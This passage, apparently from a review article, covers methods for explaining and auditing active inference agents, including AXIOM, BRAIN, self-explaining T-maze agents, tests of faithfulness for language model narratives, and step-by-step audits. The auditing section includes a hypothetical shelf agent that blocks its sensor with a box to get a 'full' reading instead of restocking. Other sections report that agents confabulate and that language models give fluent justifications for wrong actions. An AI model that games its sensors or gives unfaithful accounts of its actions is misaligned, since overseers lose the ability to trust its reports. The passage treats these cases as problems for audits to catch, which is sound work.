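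Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. They gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn each game and averaged its total reward over ten runs. AXIOM had the highest average in six games, sometimes by a wide margin. In Hunt, it scored 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied for the best score in two games and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues describe it as equal or better in every game. Removing merging lowered AXIOM's score sharply in some games, including Hunt, where it fell to 48.

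An inspector can directly read the position, colour and size of an object in AXIOM, because the designers fixed how these features relate to the pixels. The types, motions and situations need interpretation. Heins and colleagues plot the learned situations on the screen and colour them by expected reward. In one game, a red cluster appears at the bottom, where the player is punished for missing the ball. It makes sense to link the cluster to this punishment, but Heins and colleagues didn't measure whether people could use such plots to predict or explain AXIOM's moves.

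The researchers did run one experiment that comes close to a test. When they changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. The researchers knew from the model's structure why this happened, so they had AXIOM identify objects by shape alone after the change, and its performance recovered. A repair that works is better evidence for their explanation than a plausible plot, although the people who made the repair had also designed the system.

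Agents can also act to learn about structure. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) have an agent in a three-ball puzzle choose the observations that best distinguish between rival models of its world. An explanation of such a choice has to mention the rival models, including those the agent later rejected.

### Neural networks in place of tables

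Researchers call an active inference agent "deep" if neural networks supply parts of its generative model. The agent in Nuijten and de Vries (2026), *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, starts with untrained networks and learns both the likelihood and the transitions. Its hidden state is a short list of numbers whose meanings are not set in advance and can change each time the networks are retrained, which happens every 100 steps.

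Nuijten and de Vries define preferences only over observations. An inspector can read those preferences because the designers supply them as a reward function. The inspector can also have the agent predict what it will observe if it follows a plan. The networks' last layer keeps a probability distribution over its weights, so the agent can calculate how much it expects to learn from a plan. But an inspector can't read a fact such as "the pendulum is swinging fast" from the hidden state.

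The tasks are four standard control problems, including swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. The agent gets no reward until it is near the goal. The table gives the share of time the agent spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Full agent | Without information gain | Best reinforcement learning agent | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
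| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot (two-jointed pendulum) | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Comparing the first two columns explains much of this agent's behaviour. Until the agent has learned how to reach a distant goal, all its plans score equally well on preferences, and only information gain gives it a reason to move. Nuijten and de Vries also mapped where the agent expected to learn. After one episode, the median expected information gain was 0.038 nats in the parts of the pendulum's range that the agent had visited and 0.105 nats in the parts it had not, and it then went to the unvisited parts with high speeds. They could draw this map, and explain the behaviour without interpreting the hidden state, because a pendulum has only two physical quantities, angle and speed, and they already knew both. A robot in a kitchen would have too many relevant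 quantities to map this way.

*BRAIN* (Basaran, Maier and Dressler, 2026) presents explainability as a main advantage of its controller, also called BRAIN. The controller uses deep active inference to manage a mobile network that carries broadband data, urgent messages and sensor signals. Every few tens of milliseconds, it decides how to divide the bandwidth and in what order to send the data. It observes quantities such as throughput and queue lengths, infers whether demand for each kind of traffic is low, medium or high, and logs its beliefs and the score of every action.

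The designers chose the names "low", "medium" and "high", so the log looks as readable as a hand-written table. But the papers don't describe the architecture of the network that links these names to the measurements. Basaran and colleagues plot the beliefs over time and find that they match intuition, becoming more certain after informative observations. They don't report how often the beliefs were correct, which would have been easy to check because the experimenters generated the traffic themselves. They also report no test with network operators. Their study does not validate the built-in explainability of active inference, which they acknowledge "has yet to be concretely validated".

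The logged scores are also harder to interpret than they seem. As BRAIN learned, the information term fell and the preference cost rose. Basaran and colleagues take this to mean that BRAIN had begun to pursue its targets. By their definition, however, a higher cost means the expected results are further from the targets, so an operator could reasonably read the same plot as a warning.

Moreover, the paper gives two formulas for the score that disagree. In one, information gain makes an action's score worse. In the algorithm, BRAIN subtracts information gain from risk, which amounts to

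preference cost − 2 × information gain − ambiguity

because risk already includes a reward for information, as it did for agent A. This formula counts information twice and makes noisy measurements attractive. An operator would have to know which formula the software uses before explaining any decision from its scores.

BRAIN did well as a controller. A shorter version by Basaran and colleagues reports a mean reward 28.3% higher than the best of three reinforcement learning agents, though the abstract describes this figure as greater robustness to changes in traffic. The plots mark "Check" actions, with which BRAIN gathers information, but the list of possible actions contains only bandwidth shares and scheduling rules, so anyone explaining a "Check" would first have to find out what BRAIN did.

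### How a label goes wrong

A learned state may combine several features. Suppose that during training the light in the T-maze is always dim when the cheese is on the right and bright when it is on the left. An agent that builds its own states needs only two, "dim light and cheese on the right" and "bright light and cheese on the left". An inspector might name them after the cheese alone, and these names would fit every training trial. If the experimenter then made the light bright with the cheese on the right, the agent would go left, and the inspector couldn't explain why from the names. A careful reader of the A table would notice the role of the light in a model with two states, but could easily miss it in one with a thousand states and 111 streams of data.

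At the end of their study, Friston and colleagues merged states that predicted the same rewards, losses and paddle positions for the current step and the next. This reduced the 1,037 states to about 700, and the agent still played without a loss. But a merged state stands for more than one possible picture, and the ball may be in a different place in each. An inspector may therefore only be able to narrow down where the agent thought the ball was to two places, because the difference did not matter for the agent's next moves.

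A label can also start out right and later stop fitting. This could happen to the agent with counts of 8 and 2 for its cue if the experimenter closed the arms for a long time, so that the agent could only look at arrows, and the cue broke and started to point at random. Each time the agent saw an arrow, it would believe with probability 0.8 that the arrow was correct, and would add 0.8 to one count and 0.2 to the other. After 1,000 arrows the counts would be 808 and 202, and the estimated reliability would still be 0.8. The state named "cheese on the right" would then mean only "the arrow tends to point right", yet the table would appear to rest on about a hundred times as much evidence as before. Once the arms reopened, it would take about 2,000 trials to bring the estimate down to 0.6.

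To find this fault, the inspector has to record where the cheese really was and check how often the agent's belief agreed. Reading the agent's tables more carefully would not reveal it, because the agent produced the evidence from its own beliefs. The same comparison would work for BRAIN's levels of demand. It is much harder for the hidden state of Nuijten and de Vries's agent, which has no names to compare with anything, and the inspector would have to repeat the comparison after each retraining.

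### Why the agent's past matters

Two agents that start with the same model can soon have different ones. Suppose two copies of the cautious agent A start with counts of 19 and 1 for their cue, which is a reliability of 0.95. They look one step ahead, always choose the move with the lowest score, and give no value to learning about the A table. The cue scores 0.709 and an arm 0.714, so both copies go to the cue and then follow the arrow they see there. One finds the cheese, so its counts become 20 and 1 and the cue's score falls to 0.702. The other gets a shock, so its counts become 19 and 2 and the cue's score rises to 0.825. On the next trial, the first copy visits the cue again, while the second goes straight to an arm.

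The second copy will keep gambling. The arms are traps, so it never sees another arrow and can't learn that its estimate of the cue's reliability is too low. If the cue is right 95% of the time, this will happen to one copy in twenty after a single trial. The current counts are enough to explain why the second copy gambles now, but explaining why it differs from the first copy requires knowing about the wrong arrow on the first trial. The counts show that there was a wrong arrow, but not when it appeared or whether the cue was worn or tampered with. Only a log of the agent's experience can supply those details.

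The point at which training stops can also affect the agent's behaviour. Friston and colleagues ended the second stage of learning once the agent could travel between 64 rewarded states. When they instead stopped at 32 and did not let the agent learn from its own play, it began to miss the ball after about 200 frames, and each miss surprised it. Someone with only the finished model could see that some transitions were missing, but not that more training would have supplied them.

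Actions are harder to explain when the networks learn in batches. Nuijten and de Vries point out that if an observation contradicts their agent's model, it affects the planned actions only after the next retraining, up to 100 steps later. An explanation of a move at step 350 therefore has to use the networks as they stood after the update at step 300. An inspector who used the networks from step 400 might conclude that the agent had ignored something that it in fact learned only at step 400.

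### How large the environments are

Learning is meant to take active inference beyond worlds that a person can write down in tables, but the worlds are still small. The arcade game has 69,984 possible states. Friston and colleagues caution that their method must be trained on every transition it will need, and that the tables grow quickly with the number of interacting objects. They also think it highly unlikely that the method would ever learn chess, because it looks for cycles of rewarded states, whereas a game of chess ends at checkmate.

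AXIOM handles full colour images of 210 by 160 pixels, but the images show plain shapes in games that people can learn within minutes. Heins and colleagues leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work, and concede that engineers supplied AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects. AXIOM's models have between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, but even the smallest is too large to read number by number. BRAIN runs on real radio equipment, with a single cell and two devices.

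Nuijten and de Vries describe their November 2026 results as a proof of concept, not a demonstration of a method that scales. Their agent failed when they put walls on the cart-pole's track, because its smooth model could not represent a collision. The methods they compared it with failed too. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) also describes active inference as hard to scale to large environments, and proposes a hierarchy of models as a remedy.

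Some ways of scaling up active inference would leave less to inspect. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) brings active inference into a form of reinforcement learning that needs no model of transitions. Such an agent may handle harder tasks, but it has no B table, or learned equivalent, where an inspector could look up what it expected its action to do.

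## Explanations that agents and language models give in words

Most people would struggle to use the table entries and score terms that have served as explanations so far, and would rather have a sentence saying why an agent entered an arm of the maze. Some researchers try to get that sentence from the agent by giving it a model of its own reasons. Others have a separate language model read a record of the agent's beliefs and actions and describe them.

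### An agent that infers its own reasons

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, Parr and Pezzulo (2021) count a machine as understanding its behaviour if it can infer why it acted and communicate this when asked. They treat this like any other inference, in which the agent has a set of possible reasons, each predicting different moves, and looks for the one that best fits the moves it made.

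Their agent makes two moves to find the reward in a T-maze with a cue and traps, like the one in the earlier examples. It is then asked to explain either its first or second move, and answers. For both tasks, it uses a generative model with two levels that run at different speeds.

The fast level covers single steps. In the maze, its hidden states are the agent's location and the side of the reward. In conversation, they are the words. Some word states set the order of a sentence, so a sentence beginning with "Please" becomes a request and one beginning with "I" becomes an answer. Others fill the gaps, for example with "explored" or "the cue". While the agent listens or speaks, it sees only the centre of the maze, a view the model treats as uninformative. The agent can therefore recall its moves without them conflicting with what it currently sees.

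The slow level changes only between the three stages of the task, which are solving the maze, listening and answering. It stores the first move, the second move, the side of the reward and which move the question was about. Together these predict the words of the answer. If the question is about the first move and that move was to the cue, the slow level predicts "did not know", "explored" and "the cue". At each step, the agent says the word it most expects to hear.

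In the simulation, the agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and went there. When Parr and Pezzulo asked about the first move, it answered that it had gone to the cue to explore because it did not know where the reward was. Asked about the second, it answered that it knew the reward was on the right and went there to find it. Both answers match the agent's recorded beliefs. It gave each side a probability of one half before the cue and was certain afterwards. However, the test was small, covering one route through the maze and two questions.

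### Stories about moves the agent never made

Parr and Pezzulo then questioned the same agent without first putting it in the maze, and gave it two chances to answer. It could not reply "I don't know".

In its first answer, the agent claimed that it did not know the reward was on the left but had found it by going straight there. This makes no sense even under the agent's own model, in which a move to the rewarded arm is evidence that the agent knew where the reward was. In its second answer, the agent claimed that it had not known, had guessed, and had guessed wrong. That story is coherent but just as false. Parr and Pezzulo call it *confabulation*, which here means a sincere and coherent explanation that is not based on what happened.

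The first answer was incoherent because the agent had no evidence about its moves, only vague prior expectations of what it would do in such a maze. It still filled each gap in the sentence with the word it most expected, even when that word was only slightly more likely than the others. The slow level normally makes the parts of a story agree, but here it held no definite story to impose on the words.

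The agent treats its own words as evidence, and it had heard its first answer before it gave the second. It had heard that it did not know where the reward was and that the reward was on the left. The slow level allows only certain combinations of knowledge, moves and reward, and one of these, an unlucky guess, was consistent with what the agent had heard.

A small calculation shows the error in this use of evidence. Suppose an agent gives each side a probability of one half, has to name one, and says "left". Under its model, it hears itself say "left" 95% of the time when the reward is on the left and 5% when it is on the right. Bayes' rule then raises its belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.95. But the agent would have said "left" wherever the reward was, so hearing itself say it is no evidence of the reward's location, and the belief should have stayed at 0.5. The agent that did solve the maze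 also became more confident about the side of the reward while answering, but its mistake about the evidence did no harm because it happened to be right.

Parr and Pezzulo conclude that all insight into one's own behaviour is confabulation, constrained to varying degrees by evidence. They side with philosophers who think that people infer their own motives much as they infer other people's. Whether or not this is true of people, it is true of the agent, which is built to produce its answers by inference. That inference can be wrong, and the agent's fluency and confidence are poor signs of whether it is, since the agent also gave its invented story fluently and confidently. Parr and Pezzulo suggest adding "I don't know" to the possible answers, but they expect this to be difficult because the agent would have to infer what it does and does not know.

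In *The active construction of past episodes*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) studied further ways such an agent can fail. In their version, a walker reaches a fork where one path leads home and the other is flooded. The walker can go back to check a signpost. The intact agent did so, took the right-hand path, and correctly explained its first move. The researchers then weakened four parts of the model in turn, mainly to understand memory disorders in people.

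| What the researchers weakened | What happened |
|---|---|
| The links that form a memory of the walk | The agent was unsure of the way home until it heard itself say "right" |
| The links from the memory to the words | It recalled the walk correctly, but explained its second move when the question was about the first |
| The suppression of the present view during the conversation | It recalled the route wrongly, but its knowledge of what to say was largely intact |
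| The retention of information between stages | It forgot the question and claimed that it did not know the way, so it checked by going right |

The two middle rows matter most for explanation. One agent remembered correctly but answered the wrong question, while the other misremembered its route but still had the right words available. So a listener who hears only the answer can't tell whether the agent's memory is accurate. In the last row, the agent combined the reason for its first move with the destination of its second, producing a grammatical sentence that a listener could easily accept.

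### What the agent's story leaves out

An agent of this kind can give a wrong reason even if its memory is perfect. The slow level stores the moves and which side the reward was on, but not the beliefs and scores that led to them.

Suppose agent C from the earlier examples had Parr and Pezzulo's slow level. C distrusts its cue and gambles on an arm without knowing where the cheese is. If it finds a shock, it can correctly explain that it did not know where the cheese was and guessed wrong. If it finds the cheese, its model counts the successful move as evidence of knowledge, so C would falsely explain that it knew where the cheese was. Half of its explanations would be false, although it remembered every move and outcome correctly.

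Agent B would give the same answers as C. The slow level does not record that B gambled because of its preferences, while C gambled because it treated its cue as unreliable. Parr and Pezzulo point out that the slow level also influences which moves the agent favours, so the states behind an explanation can be among the causes of the behaviour. This influence would not help distinguish B from C if the slow level of both agents started without favouring any move. To tell the two reasons apart, the agents would have to store their beliefs and score terms at the moment of choice. They could then look up their reasons instead of inferring them from what they did.

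### A proposed architecture for introspection

Albarracin and colleagues want an agent to infer its own state of mind as well as its reasons, and they propose an architecture with three levels:

- **The first level** infers the state of the world and chooses visible actions, as the maze agents do.
- **The second level** takes the first level's estimates as its data. It infers and controls what the agent is attending to.
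- **The third level** does the same with the second level's estimates. It represents how aware the agent is of where its attention lies.

The proposal borrows the terms "transparent" and "opaque" from the study of consciousness, where they mean roughly the opposite of what they usually mean in discussions of AI. A process is transparent if the system uses it without being able to examine it, much as a person looks through a clean window without noticing the glass, and opaque if the system can examine it. The higher levels are meant to make the lower ones opaque in this sense.

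In the maze, the agent might trust the arrow at the first level 80% of the time when it is attentive and 60% when it is distracted. If the second level assigns equal probability to attention and distraction, the agent should trust the arrow 70% of the time. The third level affects how well the agent notices that it is distracted. Such an agent could report that it went left because of the arrow but had hardly looked at it. An agent with only the first level could not report this, because it has no state that represents its own attention.

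A "self-report interface" would then translate the contents of the levels into ordinary language. Albarracin and colleagues suggest using a large language model for this, and acknowledge that such models are black boxes. The agent's beliefs would therefore reach the human reader through the kind of system that the architecture is meant to replace.

Albarracin and colleagues proposed this design but did not build the agent, simulate its explanations or show them to users. They point to earlier models that report their own emotional states, and the design's three levels come from a 2021 model of attention by Sandved-Smith and others. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes the simulation that accompanied that model. An agent listened for unusual sounds, and it stayed distracted for longer when its third level gave it little awareness of its own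 attention. This result supports the model as an account of attention, but the agent did not explain anything.

In the proposal as Albarracin and colleagues describe it, the higher levels receive estimates of states. An agent could use these to report what it believed and how closely it was attending. To explain why it chose an arm over the cue, it would also need the scores of both moves, which better engineering of the interface would not provide.

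### Plausible and faithful explanations

The agent that claimed to have guessed wrong gave a plausible explanation of something that never happened. Researchers who study language models distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation seems or how well it matches human reasoning, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the decision. An explanation can be faithful even if the decision was wrong. If an agent follows a broken cue into the shock, for example, "it trusted the arrow" is a faithful explanation.

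Language models are good at producing plausible explanations. They are trained to give coherent and helpful answers, and they tend to agree with their users. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Asking readers whether an explanation convinces them therefore does not measure its faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a language model can examine its own reasoning, because it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to that process.

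Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires changing something and observing the effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in requiring such a test and in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical version. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the prediction more accurate. Language models' explanations of themselves do improve these predictions, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as made up.

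*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers have to rely on such indirect tests because they can't directly observe how a language model reaches a decision. It adds that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may disagree. Explanations are easier to test for an active inference agent with written tables, because one can compare an explanation directly with the beliefs and scores the agent uses to choose.

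### Language models that narrate a record

A record helps only if someone compares the narrative with it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, language models narrating an active inference agent's behaviour gave fluent justifications for wrong actions in 80–95% of cases, with 20 cases per model.

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) place a structured report between the record of what an agent did and the narrative that explains it. The agents are language models that answer questions by searching the web, running code and reading documents. They have no generative model of the kind discussed here, but they produce a *trace*, a log of every action and its result.

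The method first splits the user's question into requirements. For example, to answer when the author of a certain book was born, the agent has to identify the author and find the date. For each requirement and step, the report records whether the agent next acts as if the requirement is settled, and whether the trace contains evidence that it is, either in the agent's notes or in what its tools returned. If the agent searches for a person's date of birth before anything has confirmed that this person wrote the book, the report labels the requirement to identify the author "ungrounded".

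A language model proposes these entries and must point to the part of the trace that supports each one. An ordinary program then discards entries whose pointers are missing or of the wrong kind and works out the labels by fixed rules. Finally, a language model writes the narrative from the report alone.

Vineis and colleagues applied this to 548 traces from three agents and compared it with two simpler methods that used the same language model. In one, the model filled in the whole report in a single attempt, and the same narrator then put it into words. In the other, the model wrote a narrative directly from the trace. An annotator built reference reports by hand for 32 of the traces.

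Each report's score was the share of the annotator's entries that it reproduced without any error. The full method averaged 0.816 and the single attempt 0.061. The table shows how human evaluators rated the narratives.

| Source of the narrative | Positive rating overall | Positive rating for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Report from the full method | 97% | 94% |
| Report from a single attempt | 55% | 48% |
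| Trace, without a report | 31% | 73% |

The narratives written directly from the trace show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Evaluators found most of them complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the trace. They judged 90% of the narratives in the second row faithful to the report the narrator worked from, but those reports were mostly wrong, so a narrative could be faithful to its report and still be wrong.

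Vineis and colleagues also tried using a language model as the judge. It rated 83% of 23 narratives written directly from the trace positively overall, while human evaluators rated 22% positively. The model did better when it could compare narratives with the reports from the full method, identifying 14 of the 16 that humans had found unfaithful.

The human evaluation covered only 12 questions, and the reference reports used the same format that the method was designed to fill. The method can explain only what the trace contains. It also has to guess from an agent's next action what the agent considered settled, and it uses a language model to do this. An active inference agent would make this step unnecessary because it computes a probability for each hidden state and can log these probabilities.

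### Checking claims one at a time

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) tested a way to check individual claims. A model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Four language models then wrote 51,200 short reports for doctors from these predictions and from scores for how much each medical test had contributed to them.

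Some reports had to state whether getting a missing test result would change the prediction. This is close to asking about the information gain of a visit to the cue. Kamalov could check the answers because the patients had taken all the tests. Kamalov hid some results, had the language models write their reports, and then restored the results to see whether the prediction changed.

These claims were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases before a program checked them. The program returned each wrong claim to the language model with the reason it was wrong, for up to three rounds. Accuracy then rose to 69% for three open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. But the program missed most errors of direction, where a report said that a finding raised the risk when it had lowered it. The open-weight models' claims about direction were correct 86% to 88% of the time with or without the check.

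Kamalov also found that the contribution scores in the record wrongly gave 12% to 23% of the total credit to tests whose results were hidden in the study, because the prediction model filled the gaps with substitute values. Those scores came from a separate method that estimates what mattered to a prediction after it is made. A maze agent's score terms don't have this problem because they add up to the number the agent uses to choose.

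### A narrative about agent C

Suppose agent C has entered the left arm and a language model explains the move as follows: "The agent believed that the cheese was probably on the left. It expected to learn little from the cue, and it liked the odds in the arm better than the safe outcome at the cue." This sounds sensible. Each claim has a counterpart in the agent's record:

| Claim | Record | Result |
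|---|---|---|
| The cheese was probably on the left | Belief of 0.5 for each side | False |
| It expected to learn little from the cue | Information gain of 0.020 at the cue and 0.693 in an arm | Correct |
| It liked the odds in the arm better | Preference cost of 1.407 in an arm and 1.204 at the cue | False |

A corrected narrative would read, "The agent did not know which arm held the cheese. It expected to learn almost nothing from the cue, whereas entering either arm would show where the cheese was. The value of that information outweighed its aversion to the risk of choosing the wrong arm. Both arms scored the same, so its tie-breaking rule picked the left one."

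A narrative can be true in every claim and still leave out the reason for the agent's choice. "The agent thought the cheese might be on the left, and it preferred cheese to a shock" is true of agent C, but it is equally true of the cautious agent A, which went to the cue. Besides checking each claim, one therefore has to remove the stated reason and compute the scores again to test whether it made the difference.

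If C's information gain is set to zero for every move, an arm scores 1.407, while the cue and staying both score 1.204, so C no longer gambles. If the preference term is made equal for every move instead, C still chooses an arm. This confirms that C gambled because of the information gain.

The two narratives about C also lead a reader to expect different behaviour, as in the test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and running the agent would show which expectation is correct. Someone who accepted the original would expect C to keep going left, even with a perfect cue. The corrected version implies that C will pick the right arm about as often as the left if it breaks ties at random, and that it will visit the cue once it trusts the cue enough.

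Explaining an agent as small as C hardly requires a language model, because a program that can check every claim against the record could also write the explanation by filling the numbers into a template. Kamalov's results give some support to this. When no test was missing, 3.0% of free-prose reports still claimed that one was, but none of the fixed-template reports did. A language model becomes more useful when an agent has thousands of terms and someone has to select the few that matter. The checking program then has to look for important terms that the explanation omits, which is harder than comparing a claim with a number.

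The words also need numerical definitions. "Probably" might require a belief above 0.5 or above 0.7, and a program that sets the threshold too low will accept misleading claims. The labels must also be correct, because a narrative that repeats a wrong label can match every number in the record and still be false.

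## Auditing an agent through its generative model

An audit has to check whether the program follows the documented model and whether the model fits the real maze, since comparing a narrative with the agent's log cannot show either. Albarracin and colleagues argued in 2023 that anyone "fluent in the operation of such models" could audit an active inference agent, but they left the methods to future research.

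The case for auditing an agent through its generative model is strongest when the auditor has full access, meaning the agent's tables, code, settings and logs, and permission to run copies of it. Such an audit could have five steps: recording the agent, replaying its decisions, comparing its predictions with outcomes, editing single entries, and comparing versions. An auditor who has only a log of actions must estimate the models from the agent's choices, which often fit several models.

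### Recording the agent and replaying its decisions

The auditor first records everything that affects a decision, including the tables A to E, the planning horizon, the objective, the method for approximating beliefs and the choice rule. For every decision, the auditor also needs the observations, the beliefs, the score of every move and the chosen action.

VERSES's documentation for its product Genius shows why the tables alone are not enough. Agents in Genius approximate their beliefs and take the highest-ranked action, although the software could use another rule. They can also update their probabilities after every observation, so an explanation based on a copy of the tables made on Monday may be wrong for a decision made on Friday. The auditor needs either a copy made at the time of each decision or the original tables and every observation since.

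Recording an agent's settings and probabilities exposes settings that nobody documented. For example, a company may be unable to say whether its agent chooses moves by sampling. The record does not show whether the settings or probabilities are correct.

In the second step, the auditor feeds the logged observations into a program written from the documented model and checks that it reproduces the logged beliefs, scores and action. This exposes code that departs from the model. Suppose the documents describe agent A, but the code subtracts the information gain twice, much like the algorithm published for BRAIN. With a perfect cue, the log contains scores of −0.18 for the cue and 0.02 for an arm, instead of the documented 0.51 and 0.71. The agent goes to the cue either way, so an auditor who compared only the actions would miss the error. If the cue's reliability falls to 0.96, the documented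 model still favours the cue, which scores 0.68 against 0.71 for an arm. The faulty code scores the cue at 0.15 and an arm at 0.02, so the agent gambles on an arm.

The auditor has to write the replay program independently, because rerunning the company's own code would reproduce any errors in it. Two correct programs may give slightly different results if they approximate beliefs, so the auditor should decide in advance how large a difference to accept. If the agent samples its actions, the replay must use the same random draws.

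A successful replay shows only that the agent did what its model implies. An agent that trusts a broken cue will pass.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The third step detects models that are wrong about the world. Suppose an agent's A table gives the cue a reliability of 0.95. The auditor records where the cheese was on 50 visits and finds that the arrow was right 40 times. A cue with a reliability of 0.95 would be right 40 times or fewer in less than one in 5,000 such series, so the table's entry is almost certainly wrong.

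An omitted hidden state is harder to find. Suppose the cue is right 95% of the time by day and 65% of the time at night, and the agent visits equally often by day and at night. Its model has no state for the time of day and gives the cue a reliability of 80%. This matches the overall count, although it is wrong for every visit. The auditor would find the fault by counting day and night visits separately, but would first have to suspect that the time of day matters.

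An auditor without that suspicion may still find a warning sign. If the agent reads the cue twice in quick succession, its model gives two wrong arrows a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The true probability is the average of 0.05² and 0.35², or 0.0625. In a thousand pairs of readings, the auditor would count about 62 double errors instead of the expected 40, too many to attribute to chance. This clustering suggests that the model lacks a state, but doesn't show which one.

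This step can't test predictions about actions the agent never takes, unless the auditor makes a copy of the agent take them. It also can't test preferences, because they are not forecasts.

### Editing one entry and running the agent again

A badly written preference can pass all three of these steps. VERSES suggests grocery store inventory as one environment for its agents. An agent there might have to keep a shelf full. Its designer writes the preference over a shelf sensor's readings, with 0.99 for "full" and 0.01 for "empty". The agent knows that the shelf is empty. It can restock, which succeeds 90% of the time and leaves the sensor accurate, or it can put a box in front of the sensor, which then reads "full" 99% of the time whatever is on the shelf.

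| Move | Preference cost | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restock | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.144 |
| Block the sensor | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

The agent blocks the sensor with a box instead of restocking. A replay reproduces the decision, and the agent's predictions are accurate. To find out why it chose the box, the auditor can edit the agent's A table so that it expects a blocked sensor to read "full" only half the time. The agent then restocks, so it must have chosen the box because it expected the "full" reading.

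This edit works because the auditor already suspected the sensor. An auditor who instead swapped the preferences for "full" and "empty" would see the agent pursue the opposite reading, as the labels suggest, and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Nothing in the model represents the designer's real goal, which was to have food on the shelf, so someone has to state it separately, in terms a person can check by looking at the shelf.

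An auditor also cannot find a missing entry by editing the existing ones. To catch the cue that gets worse at night, the auditor would have to add a new state to the model, which, like splitting the counts, they would think to do only if they already suspected the problem.

### Comparing two versions part by part

An update to an agent may change several parts at once. Suppose a new version of agent A has agent B's preferences and agent C's distrust of the cue, and now gambles on an arm. The auditor can test all four combinations of the old and new parts. In the table, a positive difference means the agent favours the arm.

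| Preferences | Believed cue reliability | Cue score minus arm score | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old (1) | −0.20 | Cue |
| New | Old (1) | +0.28 | Arm |
| Old | New (0.6) | +0.47 | Arm |
| New | New (0.6) | +0.95 | Arm |

Either change alone would have made the old version gamble. An auditor who started from the new version and undid each change separately would therefore still see the agent gamble in both tests, and could wrongly conclude that neither change mattered. Comparing the scores avoids this mistake, because the new preferences add 0.48 to the difference and the new belief about the cue adds 0.67, whichever change is made first.

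The contributions add up because one change affects only the preference cost and the other affects only the information gain. In plans with several steps, changes can interact, so the auditor may have to test many combinations of them, up to 1,024 for an update with ten changes.

Comparing versions misses every fault that both versions share. If neither has a state for the time of day, the comparison will not reveal the omission. The method also assumes that the states of the two versions correspond, which may not be true if the agent has relearned its states.

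### Empowerment as a measure of agency

These checks are for particular faults, but Wilson and colleagues (April 2026) want to use the generative model more broadly, to classify agents. They think that common definitions of AI agency rely too much on autonomy, as in the numbered levels of driving automation. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they propose that an agent's actions must be *intentional* (based on its beliefs and desires), *rational* (following from its understanding of the world) and *explainable* (traceable by an observer to those internal states).

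The third criterion is ambiguous. If it requires only that the action has causes inside the agent, the first criterion already covers it. If it requires that an observer can find those causes, a system could become more of an agent just because researchers developed better tools for studying it.

To measure agency, Wilson and colleagues use *empowerment*, which is how strongly an agent's actions can determine what it observes next. It is the largest possible *mutual information* between the two:

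empowerment = maximum of { H[ P(o) ] − average over actions of H[ P(o | a) ] }

Here *a* is an action, *o* the next observation and H the entropy in bits. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. An action contributes to empowerment if it leads to observations that the other actions don't produce.

Their T-maze has three actions (left, right and cue) and four observations (cheese, shock, an arrow to the left and an arrow to the right). The agent does not observe which arm it is in. This gives three values:

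- **At the start, 1 bit.** Either arm brings cheese or shock with equal probability, and the cue brings either arrow with equal probability. Every action therefore leaves 1 bit of entropy. Choosing the cue half the time makes all four observations equally likely, which gives P(o) its maximum entropy of 2 bits. The difference is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The agent effectively has two actions, because left and right have the same possible results.
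- **In an arm, 0 bits.** After entering an arm and finding cheese, the agent will see cheese whatever it does. Both entropies are zero.
- **After the cue, 1.585 bits.** If the arrow pointed right, going right brings cheese, going left brings a shock, and staying at the cue brings the same arrow. No action leaves any entropy, and choosing each a third of the time gives P(o) an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

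Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high "agency phenotypes", and in their abstract they attribute the differences to "structural manipulations of the generative model". But they calculated all three values for one agent with one unchanged model, at three points in the task. The differences reflect the options available to the agent at each point, not a change in the kind of agent it is.

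The paper also fixes the agent's beliefs at their true values, so it can't show how a different model would change the result. Agent C's model does change it. After an arrow to the right, C gives cheese a probability of 0.6 in the right arm and 0.4 in the left, so the two arms hardly differ. Its empowerment, according to its own beliefs, is 1.01 bits instead of 1.585. But an auditor can already read C's distrust of the cue in the A table, where it is easier to interpret.

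Empowerment calculated from beliefs is also inflated for overconfident agents. An agent that fully trusts a cue pointing at random would score 1.585 bits after visiting it, but its true empowerment would still be 1 bit because the cue carries no information.

Preferences also don't affect the three values. An agent that seeks shocks has the same empowerment in each situation as one that seeks cheese. Wilson and colleagues discuss an alternative, "actual" empowerment, which counts only the actions that the agent would choose. Their example is a footballer who could send the ball anywhere but, in front of an open goal, will only shoot. An agent that loves cheese will certainly go to the cue and then to the cheese, so it always scores 0 by this measure and would count as having the least agency, even though it is the most purposeful agent in the maze.

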